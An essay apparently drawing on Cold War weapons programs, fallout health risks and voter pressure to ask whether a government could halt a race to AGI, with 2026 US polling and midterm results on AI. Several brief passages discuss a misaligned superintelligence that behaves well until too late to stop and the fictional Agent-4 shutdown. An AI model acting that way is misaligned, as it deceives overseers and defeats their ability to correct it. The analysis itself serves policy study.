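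South Africa's nuclear bombs had become much less useful by the time F. W. de Klerk's government gave them up. The country had feared Soviet-backed forces in the region, above all the Cuban troops in Angola, but a 1988 agreement provided for those troops to leave. The Cold War was ending, and de Klerk wanted to end South Africa's isolation. Some observers suspect that his government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the Black majority government likely to follow.

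Very few people knew about South Africa's nuclear weapons program, so President F. W. de Klerk did not have to persuade a legislature or an industry that depended on it. This secrecy made the program easier to stop, although secrecy is usually a reason to expect recklessness. It would make an AGI project easier to stop only if the person in charge already wanted to stop it.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

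From 1946, the US Air Force tried to build a bomber that could stay in the air for days on a nuclear reactor. The shielding needed to protect the crew made the aircraft extremely heavy, and a crash could have scattered radioactive material. Engineers flew a working reactor aboard a modified bomber in the 1950s, but it never powered the plane.

The US program to build a nuclear-powered bomber had strong supporters in Congress. In December 1958, the magazine *Aviation Week* helped their case by reporting, incorrectly, that the Soviet Union was already flying one. President Eisenhower publicly doubted the report but left office without ending the program. President Kennedy canceled it in March 1961, after about 15 years and $1 billion, saying that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. By then the Air Force had long-range missiles and bombers that could refuel in the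 air, and the Navy had submarines that could launch missiles.

This case is weak evidence of caution. Kennedy stopped the aircraft mainly because it did not work, though it might also have been dangerous. The case also shows how long a state can keep paying for a failing project, since a private company would probably have run out of money or patience sooner.

### Conditions for a halt

| Program | Who could stop it | Substitute | Belief about the rival | Cost of reversing the halt |
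|---|---|---|---|---|
| US germ weapons, ended 1969 | The president | Nuclear weapons | Capable, but little known | Two to three years to rebuild production |
| US chemical weapons, kept in 1969 | The president | Nuclear weapons, in the critics' view | Large stockpile, ready for battle | Nine to twelve months to resume production of nerve agents |
| Nuclear tests, halted 1958–61 | Each government separately | Designs already tested | Likely to keep improving its weapons | Weeks underground, months in the atmosphere |
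| South African bombs, dismantled 1990–91 | The president | Conventional forces and better foreign relations | Cuban troops leaving | Years, under international inspection |
| US nuclear-powered aircraft, canceled 1961 | The president, with Congress controlling the money | Missiles, submarines and refueled bombers | Rumors of a Soviet aircraft | Years, with no assurance of success |

Legal authority was necessary in every case but explains little, since Nixon had as much power over chemical weapons as over biological ones and ended only the biological program. Eisenhower could have tried to cancel the nuclear-powered aircraft but chose not to make the political effort. The weapon's value better explains which programs ended for good. American officials thought they could do without biological weapons and nuclear-powered bombers, and South Africa no longer needed its nuclear bombs. Both superpowers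 still expected to learn something useful from nuclear tests, and their halt in testing lasted less than three years.

Leaders are reluctant to halt a program when the halt would be hard to reverse, which is why Wheeler brought up the two to three years. Once they have stopped, the same difficulty helps keep them from starting again. The test moratorium was easy to enter partly because each side could leave it, and the Soviet Union left when it chose to.

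### Whether anything could replace AGI

Nixon could give up biological weapons because nuclear weapons were a more reliable way to threaten the Soviet Union. A president who expected to need AGI mainly to deter an attack might also see nuclear weapons as a substitute, provided they would still work against a rival with superintelligence. James Fearon thinks they could. A president who believed Aschenbrenner would expect superintelligence to defeat every other weapon, and would conclude that nothing could replace it.

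Unlike nuclear weapons, AGI would also have many uses besides war, such as finding flaws in software, running an economy and speeding up medical research. When Nixon gave up germ weapons, no large company lost its main product and voters lost nothing they used in their jobs. A government that halted AGI would give up benefits that much of the public might want, although weaker AI systems could provide some of them.

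Such systems are probably the most believable substitute. In the sequel to *AI 2027*, the President orders Agent-4 shut down when he has Elara-3 to continue the work. Nixon likewise gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones. A government might therefore be more willing to ban a particular kind of AI, such as models whose reasoning nobody can read, than to halt the whole field. But the dangerous kind of AI may also be the most useful, as Agent-4 is in *AI 2027*, whereas biological weapons were more dangerous than chemical weapons and less useful.

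An exemption for defensive research would also be harder to write for AGI than for biological weapons. Biologists can develop a vaccine from a small sample of a germ, without stockpiling it or building sprayers. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group could therefore separate defensive research from work on mass production and delivery, although it admitted that defense required some offensive research. Researchers who wanted to study how a misaligned superintelligence behaves might have to build one, and a single copy could be enough to cause a disaster.

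An AGI program could also be restarted faster than a germ weapons program. A government that paused training but kept its datacenters, engineers and model weights could resume within days. This should make a pause easier to accept, but a president might care much more about the lost time, because a rival could use those months to overtake. Nixon could tolerate a gap of two or three years because the United States still had nuclear weapons. Biopreparat escaped full discovery for fifteen years. A secret program that lasted that long would be far more dangerous in a race to AGI, so a president would have good reason to demand the inspections that Nixon did without.

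### Programs that never stopped

These cases all involve governments that stopped, so they can't show how often governments stop. Of the ten countries known or widely believed to have built their own nuclear weapons, only South Africa has given them up. The rate would be much higher than one in ten if the count included countries such as Sweden and Brazil, which ended their nuclear weapons efforts before they had a bomb. This difference may matter for AGI, because it suggests that governments find it easier to abandon a weapon before they possess it. But the countries that stopped early may simply have wanted the bomb less.

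There is also a bias in the other direction, because governments may have stopped secret programs that never became public. South Africa's might have stayed secret if de Klerk had not disclosed it.

The hydrogen bomb is a closer match for AGI than any of the programs that ended. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission unanimously recommended against an all-out effort to build it. They warned that its destructive power had no natural limit and argued that US atomic bombs would be an adequate reply even if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb. President Truman had the authority to hold back, but in January 1950, after other advisers told him the Soviet Union could build the weapon, he ordered the work to go ahead.

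## Health risks accepted in Cold War nuclear programs

Truman's hydrogen bomb program and the wider American nuclear buildup required frequent test explosions. From 1951 to 1962, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that developed the country's nuclear weapons, held nearly 100 tests above ground in Nevada. Its officials expected some radioactive dust, or fallout, to land on people downwind. They considered the danger small and for years did not tell those people how to avoid most of it.

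### Why the tests came to Nevada

The United States held its first peacetime tests on Pacific atolls, which were remote but difficult to supply. The military then asked Howard Hutchinson, a Navy meteorologist, whether it could test safely at home. Hutchinson thought it could, but noted that the prevailing winds would carry some fallout east from any site in the Southwest, whereas fallout from the North Carolina coast would blow out to sea. Ortmeyer and Makhijani (1997), two critics of the program, point out in *Let Them Drink Milk* that an Air Force meteorologist had also recommended the East Coast in 1948. In March 1949 the AEC decided against a continental site, except in a national emergency.

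After the Korean War began in June 1950, the military doubted that it could spare ships and aircraft for the next Pacific test series, so the AEC resumed its search for a continental test site. Acquiring land on the Carolina coast would have taken at least a year and displaced many residents, but the Air Force already controlled a gunnery range in Nevada, much closer to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. By an early count that left out Las Vegas, 4,100 people lived downwind within 125 miles of the range, compared with more than 15,000 for a site in New Mexico and 350,000 for one in Utah.

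In August 1950, a panel that included the physicists Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller concluded that fallout from the Nevada test site was not expected to injure anyone, but that some people might receive "a little more radiation than medical authorities say is absolutely safe." Truman approved the site on December 18, and the first bomb exploded there on January 27, 1951. Los Alamos was in a hurry for results before the Pacific tests that spring.

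This decision is evidence that officials were willing to take risks, because they knew of a danger and had slower alternatives but chose to save time. However, they created a larger risk than the one they accepted. Fermi suggested that people in the path of heavier fallout stay indoors and take showers, which would protect them from dust on their skin but not from contaminated food.

### How fallout reached the thyroid

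Nuclear explosions produce radioactive iodine-131. Wind spreads it, and rain washes it onto pastures, where cows eat it with the grass. Each cow grazes a large area and passes some of the iodine into its milk, so children who drink the milk take in iodine gathered from a wide area. The thyroid gland collects iodine to make hormones, so it receives a concentrated dose. Children receive higher doses than adults because they drink more milk and have smaller thyroids.

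Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so less than 1 percent remains after eight weeks. Families could have avoided most of the dose by switching to powdered milk during each series of tests and for a couple of months afterwards.

### What the AEC knew and what it told people

The AEC learned early how far fallout could travel. Dust from the first atomic test, in 1945, contaminated packing material in Indiana and fogged Kodak's film. In January 1951, snow carried fallout from Nevada onto Kodak's headquarters in Rochester, New York. Kodak threatened to sue, and the AEC began sending film manufacturers maps and forecasts of contamination. An executive of the industry's trade association confirmed in the Las Vegas Sun's *Study's slow release may mean more thyroid cases* that the government had given regular warnings, although he joined the association only in 1967.

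The danger from milk became clear later. In 1953, researchers at Hanford, the government's plutonium plant in Washington State, found that sheep fed iodine-131 passed it into their milk, and inferred that cows would too. At a UN conference in 1955, scientists from General Electric, which ran Hanford, argued that the permitted level of iodine-131 in air was 10,000 times too high for grazing animals. They recommended cutting it by about the same factor to protect people who drank milk from contaminated pastures.

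The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Exposure of the American People to Iodine-131 from Nevada Nuclear-Bomb Tests* (1999) says that scientists in the 1950s did not fully recognize the health effects of iodine-131. That is a reasonable defense of the people who chose Nevada in 1950, but a poor one of those who ran the large test series of 1957. Days after that series ended, a fire at Windscale, a British plutonium plant, released up to 27,000 curies of radioactive iodine, and British officials had farmers throw away the milk from 200 square miles. The American tests of the 1950s released about 150 million curies over a much larger area. Ortmeyer and Makhijani found that the US government never ordered anyone to discard milk.

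The AEC's early publicity aimed to reassure people. Before the first test, officials discussed making the public "feel at home with neutrons trotting around." Their draft announcement included a page on radiation safety, but the final version left it out after the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to any mention of radioactive danger.

In May 1953, heavy fallout reached St. George, Utah, and officials asked its roughly 4,500 residents to stay indoors for two hours. The Public Health Service then tested a carton of store-bought milk, although most people in the area drank milk from their own or their neighbors' cows. One of the agency's fallout monitors later said the laboratory treated milk samples with an acid that removed any iodine.

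In 1962, an AEC scientist estimated that the thyroids of children in St. George might have absorbed 120 to 440 rad of radiation from the 1953 fallout. A mammogram delivers roughly 0.4 rad. The AEC tried to suppress the report, then released it with a caution about its conclusions. When iodine levels in milk exceeded federal guidelines, Utah and Minnesota decided to divert the milk from sale. But the Federal Radiation Council, whose members included the AEC's chairman and the Secretary of Defense, ruled that the guidelines should not apply to fallout without further study.

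The AEC's silence about contaminated milk more likely came from concern that frightened residents might try to close the test site than from urgency. A warning would not have delayed any tests, and the AEC was already sharing its fallout forecasts with film manufacturers.

### Estimating the cancers

In 1983, Congress ordered a study of the iodine doses, and the National Cancer Institute published it in 1997. During the tests, fewer than 100 stations around the country had measured fallout, mostly by catching it on sticky film. Researchers used those readings to estimate how much iodine-131 had landed in every county for each test, how much had passed into milk, and how much milk people had drunk. They estimated an average thyroid dose of about 2 rad for some 160 million Americans.

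The institute's statistician Charles Land then calculated how many cancers these doses would cause. For each age group, he multiplied the number of people, their average dose, the added risk per rad and their normal lifetime risk of thyroid cancer (Land, 1999, *Copy of the Memorandum from Dr. Charles Land to Dr. Richard Klausner*).

For example, about 6.93 million American girls were between one and four years old in 1952, and their average dose was 6.7 rad. Studies of children exposed to x-rays and gamma rays suggested that each rad received at that age raises the lifetime risk of thyroid cancer by 9.8 percent. For the central estimate, Land assumed that iodine-131 does 0.66 times as much harm per rad, so the increase is about 6.5 percent per rad. A dose of 6.7 rad would then raise a girl's risk by 43 percent. Her normal lifetime risk is 0.64 percent, so the fallout adds about 0.28 percentage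 points, or 19,200 cancers among these girls. The total for everyone under 20 is about 49,000, three-quarters of them from exposure before the age of five.

Land estimated that errors in the dose estimates and in the x-ray studies could make this total 4.3 times too high or too low, which gives the institute's range of 11,300 to 212,000 extra thyroid cancers. The range does not include uncertainty in the figure of 0.66, although scientists disagree about it. The central estimate would be about 7,500 with a figure of 0.1 and about 75,000 with a figure of 1. The method also assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose even at tiny doses, which some scientists dispute.

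The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council concluded that the true number of thyroid cancers caused by fallout is probably in the lower part of the estimated range, because cancer registries show little sign of an increase that follows the pattern of fallout. But registries could easily miss such an increase. Even 49,000 cases would be only about 4 percent of the 1.2 million thyroid cancers expected nationwide over 70 years, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Panel rejects screening for thyroid cancer*.

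### How many people died

Radiation-induced thyroid cancer is rarely fatal, and about 90 percent of patients are alive 30 years after diagnosis. A fuller count of deaths has to include other cancers and external radiation from fallout on the ground. A federal study that included both estimated that nuclear tests by all countries caused about 11,000 deaths in the United States. The National Academies' 2003 summary of the study attributed most of these deaths to thyroid cancer. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), which Makhijani heads, instead attributes them to external radiation, which fits better with thyroid cancer's high survival rate. IEER then adds its own estimates for radiation from inside the body.

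The economist Keith Meyers estimated far higher death tolls by comparing death rates in counties that received different amounts of fallout at different times. An early draft (Meyers, 2017) gave a "back of the envelope" figure of 330,000 to 441,000 deaths. Later that year, Quartz's *US nuclear tests killed far more civilians than we knew* (2017) reported a higher range.

| Estimate | What it counts | Number |
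|---|---|---|
| Land | Thyroid cancers from iodine-131 in Nevada fallout | 11,300–212,000 |
| IEER | Deaths from those thyroid cancers | About 2,500 |
| Federal study | US cancer deaths from external radiation, tests by all countries | About 11,000 |
| IEER | All US cancer deaths, tests by all countries | About 17,000 |
| Meyers, as reported by Quartz | US deaths attributed to fallout, 1951–1973 | 340,000–690,000 |

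Meyers's range is 20 to 40 times IEER's total, although it covers a shorter period. For that range to be right, fallout would have to be much deadlier per rad than studies of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors suggest, or the doses would have to be much larger than the National Cancer Institute estimated. The comparison also relies on county fallout figures that the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council judged very uncertain. Rainy dairy counties may have differed from dry ones in other ways that affected death rates. An estimate in the thousands or low tens of thousands is better supported.

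### Courts and compensation

By the late 1970s, people had filed hundreds of claims against the government over cancers they blamed on fallout from nuclear tests. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the government for negligence, but excludes decisions that involve policy judgment. In 1984 a federal judge in Utah held the government liable for some of the cancers, partly because it had failed to warn people. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987, holding that the exclusion covered decisions about safety and public warnings at the test site. It did not find that the fallout was harmless. Soldiers had even less recourse, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1950 that they could not sue the government over injuries from their service.

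The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 paid $50,000 to people who lived downwind of nuclear tests and developed certain cancers, and up to $75,000 to people who had taken part in the tests. Applicants did not have to prove that radiation caused their illness. The program expired in June 2024, and Congress revived it in a tax and spending law on July 4, 2025. According to Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025), the law raised both payments to $100,000 and added people who lived in New Mexico for at least a year between 1944 and 1962. It also covers communities near waste from the Manhattan Project. Legis1 reports that residents of those communities have filed more than 23,000 claims. The deadline for new claims is the end of 2027.

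The first compensation law came 39 years after the first Nevada test. The AEC no longer existed by then, so the money did not come from its budget. A cost that distant could hardly have slowed the program. Officials choosing the site in 1950 worried much more about public opinion than about lawsuits, so it is hard to show that legal immunity made them take the risk, though it did remove a later reason to change course.

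Kodak's experience suggests how secrecy and legal immunity worked together. The company could see that its film was ruined, trace the cause and threaten to sue, and it got fallout forecasts within a year. A family in Utah had no way to detect radioactive iodine in milk, and any cancer might appear decades later.

### The Green Run

On December 3, 1949, Hanford deliberately released radioactive gas. American intelligence wanted to find Soviet plutonium plants by detecting their emissions from a distance, and it needed a strong source to practice on. Hanford normally let its used reactor fuel cool for 90 to 100 days so most of the iodine-131 would decay before workers dissolved the fuel. For this test, they dissolved "green" fuel that had cooled for about 16 days.

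The Green Run at Hanford released almost 28,000 curies of radioactive material, including roughly 8,000 of iodine-131, and the material spread over southeastern Washington and Oregon. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet by Congress's auditors, also describes 12 other releases at three sites between 1948 and 1952. Nobody warned the people downwind of Hanford, and the government kept the Green Run classified until 1986.

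Hanford's managers had lengthened the cooling time partly to protect the public, so the Green Run meant knowingly setting aside a precaution for one experiment. Still, the plant's routine operations released roughly half a million curies of iodine-131 in 1945, when it was rushing to make plutonium for the first bombs. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton set up to investigate such cases, concluded that the initial secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation (quoted in AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments*, 1995).

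### Totskoye and the Techa river

The Soviet Union took greater risks. On September 14, 1954, a bomber dropped an atomic bomb of about 40 kilotons, roughly twice the power of the Nagasaki bomb, near the village of Totskoye in the southern Urals. About 45,000 soldiers then practiced an attack across the area so that commanders could learn whether an army could fight on a nuclear battlefield. The commanders had the bomb detonated about 350 meters above the ground, which reduced local fallout, but they still sent men near ground zero the same day. The soldiers had to keep the exercise secret for decades, and no reliable count of the resulting illnesses exists. The United States also sent tens of thousands of soldiers to exercises at its Nevada tests.

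From 1949 to 1956, managers at Mayak, the first Soviet plutonium plant, poured liquid waste containing about 2.75 million curies of radioactivity into the small Techa river, most of it in 1950 and 1951. About 28,000 people lived along the river, and many drank from it. After a survey in 1951 revealed severe contamination, the plant diverted most of the waste to a lake. The authorities moved about 7,500 villagers, some only after years, and told them little about why. Later studies found higher rates of leukemia and other cancers among the river's residents.

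Managers at Mayak could have stored their most radioactive waste in underground tanks, as Hanford did, but building enough tanks would have taken time and steel that the Soviet government wanted for the bomb. Urgency therefore explains the dumping of waste in the Techa River better than it explains the American silence about milk. It explains much less about the villagers' long wait, because the Soviet Union already had the bomb by then.

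### An agency that regulated itself

The AEC both ran the Nevada tests and decided what dose was safe for people nearby. It had a similar conflict of interest in civilian nuclear power, which it promoted and regulated until a separate regulator took over in 1975. In their history of early nuclear regulation, Mazuzan and Walker describe a persistent effort to protect the public without imposing rules that would hold back the industry. Weapons tests had even less independent supervision. Before 1954, the Los Alamos laboratory and the Army monitored fallout from tests they helped run.

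Utah and Minnesota acted on contaminated milk although the Federal Radiation Council would not. Their health officials had no weapons program to protect, which suggests that the AEC's double role made a difference. But Windscale also belonged to a government agency that made plutonium for bombs, and British officials removed contaminated milk within days of the fire there. The fire was hard to conceal, and the British program did not depend on repeating the release, so throwing away milk did not call the program into question.

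### Precautions and comparisons with private industry

The AEC did take precautions, some of which slowed its work. It set limits on external radiation exposure for people near the Nevada test site, postponed tests when the wind was unfavorable, and held its most powerful explosions in the Pacific. However, the exposure limits did not cover radioactive iodine in milk, and avoiding wind toward Las Vegas often meant sending fallout toward smaller towns in Utah. In the Pacific, fallout from a hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 forced the evacuation of 239 people in the Marshall Islands. Public protest eventually helped bring about the 1963 treaty that ended American tests in the atmosphere.

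Private companies of the period also hid serious harms. In 1935, executives at two leading American asbestos companies agreed in letters that they wanted as little publicity as possible for the lung disease asbestos caused. Cigarette manufacturers spent decades disputing the evidence that smoking causes cancer, and cigarettes killed far more Americans than fallout did, even by Meyers's estimate. Lawsuits did not drive the asbestos company Johns-Manville into bankruptcy until 1982. Commercial pressure was therefore also very slow to restrain companies when a disease took decades to appear.

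These cases show that states will expose their own citizens to known dangers in a weapons race, but they don't show that states accept more risk than companies do. The Soviet and American programs were both state-owned, yet Soviet managers accepted greater risks, perhaps partly because they faced no corporate lawyers like Kodak's, no state health departments, and no newspapers free to investigate. An AGI project, whoever owned it, would resemble the Soviet programs more closely if it kept its test results secret and answered to no outside regulator.

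The officials who approved these programs also ran little personal risk, since AEC commissioners worked in Washington and did not drink the milk that fallout contaminated around St. George, Utah. A misaligned superintelligence could kill the people who approved it along with everyone else, so officials who believe the danger is real should be more careful than the AEC was. But they may not believe it. The 1950 panel included some of the world's best physicists, and it expected little more than slightly too much radiation.

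## Voters and the pace of state programs

American voters have helped to slow several state programs, and they have helped to speed one up in response to a danger that turned out not to exist. Families downwind of the Nevada tests lost in court, but they could still vote, and by the late 1950s many parents elsewhere shared their fear of fallout.

### The campaign against fallout

Fallout became a national issue in 1954, when the hydrogen bomb test that forced the evacuations in the Marshall Islands also contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and one of its crew died. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests and lost 41 of the 48 states. Opinion then shifted, and in April 1957 Gallup found that 63 percent of Americans would stop the tests if every other country did too.

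Critics of nuclear testing still had to show that fallout was getting into people's bodies. In December 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began asking parents for their children's baby teeth, and they eventually collected about 300,000. They were looking for strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that the body stores in bones and teeth because it resembles calcium. Unlike iodine-131, it remains there for decades. Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the survey, published early results in *Science* in November 1961, showing rising levels in children born in the early 1950s. That same month, roughly 50,000 women in 60 cities joined a one-day strike against nuclear weapons.

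Public opinion sometimes opposed restraint. In July 1961, during the nuclear test moratorium, Gallup found that Americans favored resuming tests by about two to one.

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both wanted an agreement. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. At first, letters to Congress were heavily against the treaty. Kennedy warned on television of children with "cancer in their bones" and encouraged a citizens' committee to campaign for ratification. In polls by Louis Harris, approval rose from about half of Americans in July to about 80 percent in September. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

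Much of that support came after Kennedy had decided to negotiate, so it can't explain his decision. The missile crisis explains the timing better. But the campaigners had spent years teaching parents about strontium in milk, which gave Kennedy an argument that voters already understood.

The treaty did not cover underground tests. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised a vigorous underground program, and about two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty. Weapons development continued, and the protests faded once fallout declined. A ban on the public release of AI models could likewise satisfy voters without restricting internal deployment.

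### The supersonic airliner

In June 1963, Kennedy also committed the government to paying most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner. Boeing later won the contract to build it. Aircraft that fly faster than sound create a loud boom that people hear all along the flight path. In 1964, the government tested the public's tolerance by flying military jets over Oklahoma City, producing 1,253 booms in six months. About a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the noise.

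Opponents of sonic booms organized against the supersonic airliner that Boeing was developing with federal money. Environmental groups joined them, and prominent economists called the plane a bad investment. President Nixon argued that without it the United States would lose its lead in aviation to the Anglo-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144, which were both already flying. In March 1971, the House voted 215–204 to end the program's funding, and the Senate agreed, 51–46. The program had cost roughly $1 billion, and Boeing never finished a prototype.

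A change in House procedure may have helped. Until 1971, members could vote on most spending amendments without anyone recording their names. Under the new rules, voters could find out how their own representative had voted on the airliner.

This is the clearest case of elected politicians dropping out of a technological race while rivals were ahead. However, only airline sales were at stake, and even those looked doubtful. Congress might have put up with a lot of noise from an aircraft it thought would prevent a military defeat.

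### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In 1958, newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop warned that the Soviet Union might have 1,000 such missiles by 1961, compared with 70 for the United States. Kennedy, then a senator, made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 campaign.

President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because American U-2 spy planes had photographed Soviet territory and found few missile sites. He couldn't publish the photographs without exposing the flights, and they covered too little territory to be conclusive. Spy satellites settled the question after the election. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, though later evidence suggested it had four.

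Kennedy won by about 0.2 percentage points, so almost any issue could have decided the election, and nobody can show that the missile gap did. The claim's effect on policy is somewhat easier to see. In February 1961, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. The new administration sped up its missile programs that spring anyway, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. The journalist David Halberstam later wrote that when Kennedy asked McNamara why he wanted 950 Minutemen if 450 would do, McNamara replied that 950 was the smallest number he could propose to Congress without getting "murdered".

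This pressure also came from the Air Force, which had asked for far more than 1,000 missiles, and from strategists, who had respectable reasons for wanting a force that could survive a surprise attack. Still, Kennedy had promised voters that he would close a missile gap, and he did not slow down when he learned that the United States was ahead.

A candidate could make the same kind of claim about AI, and it would be harder to disprove because a satellite can photograph a missile launcher but can't show how capable a model in a Chinese datacenter is. A president who knew China was behind might again be unable to say so without exposing a source.

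### Apollo without a majority

In May 1961, Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon. That month, Gallup told people that the project might cost $40 billion, or about $225 each, and asked whether they wanted to spend it. 33 percent did, and 58 percent did not. Roger Launius, a historian who collected polls from the period, found that the only time a majority thought Apollo was worth its cost was around the landing in July 1969.

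Apollo nevertheless ran at close to full speed. NASA received more than 4 percent of federal spending at its peak in the mid-1960s, and the program employed about 400,000 people. The longest interruption came after a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967. Engineers redesigned the spacecraft, and the next crew flew 21 months later.

Support for almost anything falls when a poll question mentions its cost, and many people who thought Apollo too expensive still admired it. Their objection was also weak, since few voters would turn against a senator over the space budget, whereas aerospace workers had a strong interest in defending it. Still, NASA's funding started to fall before the landing, and the agency canceled the last three planned missions in 1970. Lukewarm opinion may therefore have shortened the program, but it didn't delay the landing.

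### Whether voters could slow a secret AGI project

Voters can hold a program to account only if they know about it, can see the harm it does, and get an election or a budget vote early enough to slow it. The supersonic airliner met all three conditions. So did Apollo, if its cost counts as a harm, but it went ahead because most people had more pressing concerns. A secret AGI project that took only months would be unlikely to meet any of these conditions.

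Congress paid for the Manhattan Project without most of its members knowing what it was. An AGI project would be harder to hide completely, since its datacenters would use so much electricity. But people could know it existed without knowing what its models could do or what safety tests had found. The missile gap suggests that partial knowledge can be worse than none, because voters who hear only about the rival will want to go faster.

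Harm from AGI might also be hard to see. The St. Louis survey worked because outside scientists could measure fallout in baby teeth that families sent them. Nobody outside a lab can inspect a model that the lab uses only internally, and a misaligned model might behave well until it was too late to stop it. Voters might react sooner to lesser harms from public models, such as lost jobs or hacked hospitals, and their anger could extend to the secret project if they knew about it.

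Timing is the most serious problem. Federal general elections take place every 24 months, so a nine-month project that begins at a random point has a 9 in 24 chance, or about 38 percent, of overlapping with one. The chance of overlapping with a presidential election is half that. In AI 2027's race ending, superintelligence arrives two months after the leak about Agent-4 and eleven months before the next federal election. The slower scenario in AI 2040 leaves time for an election before superintelligence arrives.

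Officials may respond to public anger before an election, as some do in AI 2027's slowdown ending. But that depends on whether they expect the next election to matter. A president who thought superintelligence would soon transform the economy might expect voters to forgive the risk-taking or be unable to punish it.

Congress approves spending every year, so a nine-month state AGI project would probably face at least one budget vote, although perhaps only a few committee members would know what the money was for. A private lab funded by investors faces no such vote, so full nationalization could give legislators a power over AGI that they now lack. Soft nationalization could be worse for accountability than either full nationalization or private control if the government imposed military secrecy on a company while investors kept providing most of the funding.

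### What Americans think of AI's pace in 2026

AI development in 2026 is far from secret, and most Americans think it is going too fast.

| Poll | When | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 2026 | About 60% | About 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The wording differs between these polls. The poll in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* was about the use of AI and included only registered voters. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that another 16 percent weren't sure. Even so, the share answering "too fast" barely changed during a year in which the government forced two models off the market and labs began calling for a slowdown.

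Labow (2026) summarizes the most recent figures for the AP-NORC polling center in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In interviews with 2,140 adults in late September, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. About 8 in 10 adults said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

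Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86 percent favored independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that people were much more worried about humans using AI to hurt others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans would like to slow AI development but not stop it.

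Small changes to a question can shift poll results considerably. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five surveys for Our World in Data. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37 percent chose it, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. The size of the negative group depends on the answer options, but it was larger than the positive group in all five surveys.

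People can fear AI without voting on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. Although 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6 percent of all the voters named AI as one of their top two issues. In AI 2027's fictional polls, by contrast, 20 percent call AI the country's most important problem before the committee votes on Agent-4.

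Voters can want slower AI without wanting the state in charge of it. In the Fox News poll, 63 percent lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and 39 percent of Labow's respondents trusted neither party to handle it well. In March, soon after the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, YouGov (2026) found that more Americans supported than opposed limits on the armed forces' use of AI tools. A president who nationalized the labs to win a race would be doing something quite different from what these voters had asked for.

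### The November midterms

AI was a campaign issue in 2026. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. The 2026 advertisements cost an estimated $60 million. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, so it has an interest in a high count. Most of the advertisements linked the companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, and relatively few warned about AI itself.

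Democrats won control of Congress on November 3. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to datacenters helped shape important races. That opposition probably wasn't the main reason for the result. About 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) show that datacenters were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. Most Republicans also opposed having a datacenter built nearby, but they mostly voted Republican.

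The races with the most AI money are hard to interpret. Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that super PACs affiliated with two rival networks spent $79 million on 68 congressional races. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation, and Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". But most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, as one would expect in a bad year for Republicans, whatever voters thought of AI.

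The networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who held similar views and had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of how much voters care about the issue.

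Voters backed bans or other restrictions in all but one of 41 local measures on datacenters in 10 states. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists their complaints as water and electricity use, noise, land use, and pressure on local grids. In Ohio, which held 21 of the votes, some towns banned all datacenters and others banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. Places where many people already disliked datacenters were more likely to hold a vote, but the exit polls suggest that the dislike is widespread.

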